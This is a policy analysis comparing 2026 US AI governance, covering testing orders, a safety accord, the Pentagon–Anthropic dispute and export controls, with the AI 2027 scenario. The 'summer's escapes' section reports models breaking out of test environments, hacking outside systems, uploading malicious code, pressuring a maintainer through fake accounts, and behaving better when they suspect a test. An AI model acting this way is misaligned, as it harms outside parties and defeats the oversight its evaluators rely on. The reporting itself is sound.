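I think a central project by 2028 is unlikely without an emergency. The existing agreements give the companies money, data and prestige without requiring them to give up control. For a central project, they would have to accept a very different bargain with rivals they distrust, and the president would have to want it. Trump's term runs until January 2029, so Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on either Trump changing his mind, though he thinks the current approach is working, or a different president taking over early. An emergency could produce such a change, as COVID did in 2020.

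A reasonable test for the start of a project would apply both parts of the workshop's definition to any frontier model, since nobody can know in advance which training run will produce AIR-10. Suppose the Energy Department and three AI companies agreed to pool their computers to train one model, with a federal director who could halt the training and a guarantee that the government would receive the weights. The project would start when that agreement took effect, even if the researchers stayed in San Francisco and the companies kept their names. A 5% shareholding, more computing credits or a new data center at Oak Ridge would not be enough.

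## What officials knew, and testing before release

After Trump ended the reporting duty in January 2025, officials depended on what AI companies chose to show them. They still did in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills. Over the next six months the administration took voluntary measures: it signed testing agreements, wrote a framework for seeing new models early and obtained safety promises from six companies.

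### Mythos Preview and the May agreements

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, traces the administration's framework to Anthropic's April announcement, which drew attention both to the model's cybersecurity capabilities and to the risk of hacking. A model that can find an unknown flaw in a program can help the program's owner fix the flaw or help an intruder exploit it, so it matters a lot who gets the model first.

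Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack that Mythos Preview found while working with one researcher. The attack effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that experts had been reviewing for two years. Finding it took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs.

Anthropic disclosed the model publicly, whereas OpenBrain in *AI 2027* tells officials about such a model in private. Because rival developers, foreign governments and members of Congress also knew about Anthropic's model, officials could no longer treat it as a matter between the White House and one supplier, whatever the company had already told them.

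The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which Congress passed in December 2025, required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026, to study more advanced AI, including AGI. The committee covers the military's own policy and has no say over when a company releases a model.

The first visible step after the Mythos announcement came on May 5, when the Commerce Department's CAISI announced voluntary agreements with several leading developers. The agreements let the government evaluate models before public release, assess them again afterward and do related research, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted much the same terms in 2024, so the main change was that more companies took part. CAISI had a new director at the time, Chris Fall. His predecessor,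 Collin Burns, who had come from Anthropic, had reportedly lost the job after four days.

### The signing that Trump called off

CAISI's agreements covered only the companies that had signed them. Meanwhile, the White House was drafting an executive order that would open early testing to any developer of a sufficiently capable model.

Some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The comparison suggested a power to block models, since the Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market until the manufacturer shows it is safe and effective. The May draft contained no such power and, like the final order, explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

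Trump was to sign the order on May 21 at an Oval Office event with technology executives, but he called it off a few hours beforehand. PBS reported that he told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and other industry leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein titled their analysis in the legal publication Lawfare "AI Governance by Phone Call".

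The calls came before the cancellation, but that doesn't establish that Sacks changed Trump's mind. The accounting firm EY attributes the delay to concerns about innovation among White House officials as well as in industry, so Trump was hearing the same argument from his own staff, and he also made it himself. Sacks probably mattered, but Trump already favored what Sacks was urging him to do.

Trump signed a revised order on June 2 with little publicity. Commentators disagreed about how much he had weakened it. Defense One's headline was *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), and Mitchell describes the May version as broader. But Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the signed text nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on May 22.

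The lobbying firm BGR Group found two notable differences between the two texts, both in the section on frontier models. The government's maximum time with a model fell from 90 days to 30, and the commerce secretary was added to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some industry officials had wanted only 14 days. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* says industry representatives had argued that a longer review would slow product releases.

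The difference between 30 and 90 days is large for a company that releases a new model every few months. Companies could refuse the review, but they still fought hard over its length, most likely because they expected refusal to be awkward in practice, especially for a firm that wanted government contracts.

### How the June order works

Most of Executive Order 14409 is about defending computer systems. Trump gave agencies 30 days to prioritize protecting military, intelligence and civilian networks. He told CISA to help local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities obtain better security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate scanning for software flaws, confirm the ones found and decide which fixes should go out first. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not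 specifically asked for money to run it in fiscal 2027.

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) covers new models in Section 3, which gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA until August 1 to develop a set of classified tests and a voluntary framework for using them.

A company can ask the government whether a model is a "covered frontier model" while still developing it. The NSA's director decides after consulting the White House and other agencies. The decision depends on the classified tests, which measure advanced hacking ability, and on a threshold that officials set as part of this process.

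If the model is covered, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". These partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive the model early so they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. The company and the government choose the partners together. Trump set no timetable for the public release that follows.

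Suppose a company wants to give a covered model to banks and power companies on October 1 and to the public on November 1. The government could have the model from September 1, 61 days before the public. Mitchell describes a 30-day review "before release", which leaves out the early release to partners and so may understate the government's head start. But 30 days is a maximum, so the company could also hand over the model on September 28 and still comply with the order.

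If the testers find that the model can break into the control systems of power plants, they can tell the company, warn the plants' operators and suggest that those operators get early access, but they cannot stop the release. Trump also set no penalty for a company that never submits a model.

Trump's order resembles Biden's reporting duty in purpose, but it works quite differently:

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
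|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those trained with more than a set amount of computing power | Those above a classified threshold of hacking ability |
| Dangers named | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, escape from human control | Hacking |
| What the government gets | Written reports on training, security and test results | Access to the model for up to 30 days |
| When it starts | When the company plans a training run | Before release to trusted partners |
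| Compulsory | Yes | No |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

A threshold based on ability can catch a dangerous model that its developer trained cheaply, but the order's tests cover only hacking. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order, and officials would have to rely on CAISI's separate agreements to learn about it.

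The Congressional Research Service said that a dangerous model could escape review if major developers declined to take part, if officials defined covered models too narrowly, or if the review was too short to reveal the risks. It also warned that federal systems holding model details and threat data would attract attackers. It saw a continuing shift from AI safety, such as aligning a model with human values, to AI security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks.

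Another gap in the June order matters more for the scenarios. The period of government access ends when a company releases a model to partners, but a company that uses its best model only for its own research plans no such release. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 in-house, so the order would have set no date for handing it over, though OpenBrain could have asked the NSA to classify it.

In May, CAISI had appeared to be the government's main tester of unreleased models, but in June Trump gave the decisive judgment to the NSA, an intelligence agency, and mentioned CAISI's parent body, NIST, only among those to consult. The NSA knows far more about hacking than CAISI and can compare a model's methods with secret ones. It also publishes much less, so outsiders lose most of their ability to check its conclusions.

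### A framework for companies' eyes only

Officials nearly met their deadline. On August 4, they went through the framework at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it and that only selected companies that might take part would know the details. The meeting was supposed to end confusion about how the government would treat frontier models, but smaller AI companies were unhappy with the secrecy, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

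There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign government could learn which kinds of attack most worry the NSA. But Trump had asked for the benchmarking process to be classified, not the framework. The procedure for applying, the limits on what officials may do with a model and the rules for choosing partners reveal little about hacking. Keeping them secret puts a small company at a disadvantage to larger competitors that know them and can plan their releases around them.

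The secrecy also leaves the framework's scope unclear. The Center for American Progress describes covered models as highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed today's most advanced ones. That is broader than the hacking threshold in Trump's order, and nobody can resolve the discrepancy without the text. On September 9 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a coalition letter asking Trump to release the framework and develop it openly. CBS News reported the next day that the White House still had not released it.

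By then companies also had a reason to doubt that the scheme was fully voluntary. Ten days after Trump signed the June order, the government used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how that action would affect companies' compliance. A developer might cooperate more if it thought officials would otherwise act without warning, or it might share less for fear that officials would use its test results to justify a ban.

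### The summer's escapes

Some of the companies' own tests went wrong while officials were working out how to test models. The August 4 meeting followed several incidents in which advanced models seemed to go rogue, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026).

By mid-September Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without authorization. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company said it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. In one case Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository from which programmers download code for their own projects.

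Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, but it blamed the faulty setup only in part. The models had seen evidence that their surroundings were real, discounted it and recklessly continued their tasks. The company judged this behavior misaligned.

Other developers had similar problems. Meta and OpenAI disclosed tests in which their models reached beyond the test environment (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Nolan mentions an OpenAI incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, in which several autonomous agents coordinated. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

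In July, Britain's AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5 with internet access and with its cyber safeguards turned off. During the testing, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the institute then replayed the scenario to find out why the model had done this. (AISI here is the British institute, which shares the initials that CAISI used until 2025.) Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks any rarer, which is evidence against the explanation that it took the target for part of the exercise. It attacked even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also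 remarked more often that they were being tested, so their better behavior might not carry over to situations they take to be real.

Officials had known since April that a model could be very good at hacking. The summer's incidents gave them evidence about whether a model would attack real targets without authorization. The tests in the June order measure ability, so two models with equal scores could pose very different risks if only one of them respected such limits.

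The incidents also showed how much the government still relied on companies to disclose problems. Apart from Britain's test, the public accounts came mostly from the developers, after the event. On September 29, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). No federal arrangement then in place required the company to pass on such warnings.

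### The accord of September 29

On the day of that report, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft, which had taken part in the August review, did not sign. The text is one page long, and the signatures are on a separate page.

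The accord calls for four layers of control at each company that trains and deploys frontier models, as Mascellino describes them:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks. The company should also ensure that its models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
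3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The arrangement resembles how a large company checks its accounts, using staff who follow procedures, internal auditors, an outside firm and an audit committee of the board. In one of the summer's escapes, for example, monitoring should detect that a model in a test has reached the real internet. If it doesn't, the internal team or the outside auditor should find the weakness, and the board committee should hear of it even if executives would rather ignore it. The board committee is the layer most relevant to the allegations about OpenAI.

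The accord goes further than the June order because it covers alignment and biological risks as well as hacking, and because it applies during training, so it includes models that a company hasn't released. But its four layers end at the company's own board. None of them includes a report to the government, so officials might not learn of a serious problem even if every company kept its word. The promises that companies made to Biden in July 2023 at least included sharing information about risks with governments.

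The accord also creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. The White House could not enforce the accord against a company that dismissed its auditor, although the other signers and the press might object. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law.

The participants interpreted it differently. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI according to Basu, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety and credited Trump. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

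An accord of this kind can still improve safety. Outside audits would be new for some companies, and an executive who has signed a promise in front of the president may find it harder to cut the team responsible for keeping it. But according to Mascellino, the accord sends the auditors' reports to the board and not to anyone outside the company, so the public has no way to tell whether the accord is improving safety.

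### "Super intelligence" in federal documents

Trump also signed an executive order that day telling agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). He had proposed the change at the United Nations General Assembly a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then let his followers on Truth Social choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won about 65% of more than 50,000 votes (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026).

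The new name applies to letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, while existing rules, contracts and grants keep the old one. The new name covers whatever US law already defines as AI. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress to consider.

The order does not change how the government treats AI companies, but it can mislead anyone comparing federal policy with the scenarios. A new federal "super intelligence" office might only run a mail-sorting program, so it would not be evidence for Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project.

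### The imagined briefing and the real response

The real administration reacted to an AI model's hacking abilities about ten months before the February 2027 briefing in *AI 2027*. The scenario was right about the kind of danger that would get Washington's attention. This is a fairly specific match, since the scenario could have featured biological weapons or mass unemployment instead. Orders and announcements cannot show whether AI also became the administration's second priority, as it does in the story.

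The scenario also anticipated that technology leaders would argue for restraint, but the real resistance began over a much milder proposal than nationalization. In May 2026, Sacks and other industry figures reportedly called Trump about a 90-day review that companies could decline. Trump's hesitation over that review makes him seem even less likely than the scenario's president to take over a company after a single alarming briefing.

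The biggest difference is how many people knew. OpenBrain keeps knowledge of Agent-2 to a small circle, whereas Anthropic announced Mythos Preview publicly. Companies, journalists and advocacy groups could therefore argue about the government's response while officials were still drafting it. Politico published a draft of the June order the day after Trump declined to sign it. But the August framework, the government's own part of the arrangement, stayed secret.

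The number of companies helps explain why the real government used different tools from the fictional one. The fictional White House can add security terms to its contract with OpenBrain because OpenBrain is the only company that matters. Real officials faced several developers with comparable models, and a clause in one company's contract would not have bound the others. A common framework, and later an accord with six signatures, was the more natural choice.

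*AI 2027* does better at predicting which agencies would matter. In the story, the Defense Department and CISA each have more officials who know about Agent-2 than the AI Safety Institute does. Trump likewise put CISA and the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, in charge and gave the institute's successor a minor role. The scenario includes nobody from the Treasury, which Trump named first among the three lead agencies. That choice makes sense because banks are obvious targets for hackers, but it would be easy to overlook in a story that treats AI mainly as a military matter.

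Companies may also have secretly shown officials models stronger than any they had announced. The public record would look the same either way, so the scenario's claim that a few dozen officials will know about the most capable unreleased model remains untested. The June order does not guarantee that officials will know about such a model.

Allied access also tests the scenario only partly. In *AI 2027*, the British institute has no right to examine Agent-3 while OpenBrain uses it only internally. The real institute worked with Mythos 5 closely enough to find a serious fault in it, but outside users had already had access to that model in June, so this doesn't show that Britain would see a model that a company kept to itself. The institute's access also depended on the US government. For 18 days in June, export restrictions barred all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5, and as Anthropic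 described them, the restrictions made no exception for an allied government's testers.

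## The Pentagon dispute with Anthropic and the order that took Fable 5 offline

The administration's requests to AI developers in 2025 and 2026 were nearly all voluntary, including early access to models and the September accord. The government went further in two cases, both involving Anthropic. In February and March 2026, Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth cut the company off from federal work after it refused to drop two limits on military use of its Claude models. In June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, and the company switched them off for everyone.

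### Two limits in a defense contract

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, at first through other contractors' platforms. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made a two-year agreement directly with Anthropic for up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same limit that summer. None of the four companies was guaranteed the full amount.

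Much of the public record of what followed comes from *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts neither side disputed. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare (roughly, weapons that choose and attack people by themselves). Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and once a model was running on a military system, it could not change the model or shut it down.

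The arrangement caused no recorded trouble until fall 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its limits and accept "all lawful uses." On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put similar language in every contract for AI services.

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its limits but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks. Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. The surveillance argument answers "all lawful uses" more directly, since a use may be lawful only because Congress has never considered it. Amodei also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

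The Pentagon held that the law and the chain of command should decide how the military uses its tools, and that a supplier should have no veto. Michael's best example was a meeting on December 4, 2025, where he said Anthropic's leaders told him that the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. If they did propose that, a commander might have had to wait for the company's approval during an operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in military decisions beyond the limits themselves.

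Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Press reports in the court record link the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Before the department took any action, Amodei told it that Anthropic did not object to the contractor's use.

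### Hegseth's ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA) to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

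It is unclear whether the Defense Production Act would have given Hegseth what he wanted, because the power to put federal contracts first is different from the power to dictate the conditions of sale. But the two limits were only contract terms, so the Pentagon could have argued that it was asking for a product Anthropic already made. Hegseth never used the act, and no court has ruled on the question.

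The two threats also conflicted, since one implied that the company was indispensable and the other that it was dangerous. A defender of the Pentagon could answer that a supplier can be both, because an unreliable supplier does more damage the more the military depends on it. But that doesn't explain the DPA threat, which would have kept Claude in the same systems that the designation removed it from. Lin took the inconsistency as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage.

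Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump posted that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that relied on it. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, his statement barred military contractors from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

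The talks continued even after Hegseth signed the formal paperwork. The next morning, March 4, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal. OpenAI had meanwhile announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

The formal designation was narrower than Hegseth's post, but customers reacted to both. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic with questions or fears about being associated with it. The company estimated that it could lose half or more of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. It still grew, though a court had suspended most of the measures by June, when a funding round had valued the company at $965 billion.

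### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth had used two laws at once, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court, as it explained in its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). In the table, "D.C. Circuit" means the federal appeals court in Washington, where Congress sent challenges under the 2018 law.

| | Designation under the 2010 law | Designation under the 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
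| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Risk covered | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | Lin suspends the designation, March 26 | Judges refuse to suspend it, April 8 |
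| Main ruling | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful by 2–1, September 25 |
| Latest status | Set aside | In force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

The government's case in California narrowed during the lawsuit. Its justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Hegseth announced the designation. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic showed that it had no such access, and the government then cited the risk that the company might tamper with a future version. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic. Michael had written that the risk grew when Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

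Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic was not an "adversary" under the 2010 law, that Hegseth had not shown he considered milder measures, and that he had no power to order contractors to boycott the company. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to buy AI elsewhere.

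The D.C. Circuit was more deferential to the government from the start. In April, during the conflict with Iran, it refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing wartime procurement, MeriTalk reported. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. He wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from doing work the Pentagon considered necessary, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

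Katsas did not accuse Anthropic of bad faith. He read the 2018 law as covering what a company does to its product, whatever its reasons. Anthropic might have no switch for turning Claude off, but it shapes the model's behavior each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon could not keep using an old version forever. On free speech, he concluded that Hegseth had acted because the company refused a contract term, not because it favored AI regulation.

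The two courts disagree less about the statutes than the outcomes suggest. Katsas said he had "no quarrel" with how Lin applied the narrower 2010 law. The courts disagree mainly about why Hegseth acted and whether he had to hear from the company first. The timing gives Katsas some support, because Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei's public refusal and tied it to the contract term. But a dispute over a contract term would explain only why a department dropped a supplier, not why it ordered every contractor to stop all business with that supplier or wrote a memo counting press statements as a security risk. The refusal probably explains why the Pentagon acted when it did, and the public argument helps explain why it acted so harshly.

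Katsas's reasoning also applies to other AI developers, because they all shape their models through training. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. That description also fits Claude's competitors. The Pentagon and its cloud providers do test each new version of Claude before approving it. These tests are a real safeguard, but they could miss behavior that a developer had deliberately hidden.

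Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in the law as covering only deceptive, subversive acts, because it appears next to "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the meaning of a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Croxton (2026) points out in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label has usually gone to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

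The Pentagon also has defenders outside government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute accepted that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. This is a good argument for changing suppliers, which Lin allowed and Amodei had offered to help with, but a weaker one for the label.

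On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse wrote on November 20 that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The government was expected to fight her August ruling as well (AP, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026).

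For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its systems and from work on defense contracts. Civilian agencies may use it, and so may defense contractors in their other work. Lin cited news reports that even the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model by April, weeks after Hegseth called the company a risk to national security.

### What the Pentagon uses instead

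In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Claude, or until about the start of September, but the work took longer. On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven, the military data system built by the contractor Palantir, had switched months earlier.

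Michael said that, regardless of the dispute's merits, relying on a single company's model had been a mistake because the leading model changes so often. In May, the department signed agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, and in August it added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil. Michael, who had led the fight with Anthropic and so had a motive to favor its competitors, also said that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both.

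Vincent's report doesn't give the number of people using these tools, but accounts from two officials who spoke to her anonymously suggest that use is uneven. One refuses to look at any document that their team hasn't run through AI at least once. The other pays for Claude at home and says 20 minutes with it gets as much done as four hours on government systems. That official could not build AI agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to email, although military trainers had been teaching sailors to build agents in July.

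This fits the slow military adoption in *AI 2027*. Some Pentagon staff still worked faster at home, even though the department had contracts with several of the world's best AI companies.

### The directive of June 12

Anthropic's next clash was with the Commerce Department, and this time the government wanted more restrictions on a model. On June 9 the company had released Fable 5 to the public. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only a limited group could use, but it has stronger safeguards, mainly against misuse for hacking and biology. Amazon researchers then got information out of Fable 5 that could help with a cyberattack, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, a DeepLearning.AI article that discloses a tie to Amazon's board.

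The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Willison (2026) describes running a short program that sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute. The replies stopped at 9:59 p.m., just over four and a half hours after the directive arrived.

The Commerce Department's directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5. It did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but Anthropic had no quick way to determine its users' nationality. Checking their location would not have helped, because the directive barred a French engineer in Boston but not an American in Paris. Many people also reached the model through other companies' software, where Anthropic might see only the company's account. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends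 Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that a business could break the rules if its own systems automatically passed a foreign employee's request to the model. The directive also barred Anthropic's non-American staff, which would have complicated running the service even for Americans.

Anthropic could have built a citizenship check with months of notice, but it had one evening, so its only safe course was to turn both models off. The restriction on foreigners therefore had the effect of a recall, which no federal agency has clear statutory power to order for an AI model.

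The government cited national security authorities and export controls. Greenberg Traurig called the June directive the first known use of such controls on a particular frontier model, but did not identify the provision. The Commerce Department normally imposes export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and its regulations let it tell a single company by letter that the company needs a license. The directive may have been such a notice.

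Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said it received only verbal evidence, and that the technique was narrow and did not defeat the safeguards in general. It reviewed a demonstration and found that the model had identified a few minor software flaws that were already known. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any bypass. Anthropic argued that, by that standard, the government would have to stop nearly every new release in the industry. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the company as saying that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent statutory process.

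If other models could do the same, restricting only Anthropic's would have made the public little safer. The government's better argument is that the demonstration suggested a more serious risk. Someone had found a gap in the safeguards within three days of the release, the model could do far more than find minor flaws if they were bypassed, and Anthropic had said that its first Mythos model was too dangerous to release broadly. Without the government's evidence, outsiders cannot tell how large the gap was.

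Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the Trump administration, said he couldn't tell whether the directive was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Either way, he found it absurd that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would keep Britain from using American models. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, was less sympathetic to Anthropic because he thought a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it.

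### How access returned

On June 26, after two weeks of negotiations, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected government organizations. In a letter to the company, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick mentioned "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work with officials on protocols and standards for assessing model security. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 was publicly available again on July 1.

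In exchange, Anthropic added safeguards against the weakness the Amazon researchers had found. Fable 5 now blocked more cybersecurity requests and passed them to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. It also redirected some harmless requests. Users soon complained about restrictions on routine programming and basic biology questions, and Anthropic promised to get better at telling legitimate work from misuse.

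Trump's June 2 order ruled out mandatory licensing. By the end of the month, though, one company had needed the government's permission to sell its best model and had changed the model to get it. In practice, this was a license, but it applied to only one company and had no published standards.

The order may also have affected competitors. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes a "government-mandated preview" before OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models in July. The official scheme was voluntary and still unfinished, but a company that had just watched Anthropic lose its newest product in an evening would have found it hard to refuse a preview, even without an order.

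### Did *AI 2027* foresee this?

In April 2026 FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had helped with the timelines for *AI 2027*, argued in its *AI 2027 Update* that events were following the scenario closely. The Pentagon had contracted directly with a leading AI company, officials had threatened to use the DPA, and safety commitments had come to look like disloyalty. FutureSearch notes that the government shut out a whole company founded on AI safety, whereas in the scenario its clearance rules push foreigners and people sympathetic to AI safety out of OpenBrain.

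The June directive, which came after FutureSearch wrote, adds to this case. Washington issued it out of worry about hacking, and it barred foreign nationals at an AI company from using their employer's models. The contracts also came early, more than a year before the late-2026 date in the original scenario. Washington has therefore already used its power over AI companies, ahead of 2027.

The resemblance is weaker in how the government treated the company. In *AI 2027*, officials use contracts and the DPA to protect OpenBrain and give it more computing power. Real officials used a contract dispute, the threat of the DPA and export controls against a frontier company. Each amendment to the fictional contract also tightens security, whereas the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove limits. The Pentagon had no plan to help run the company or direct its research.

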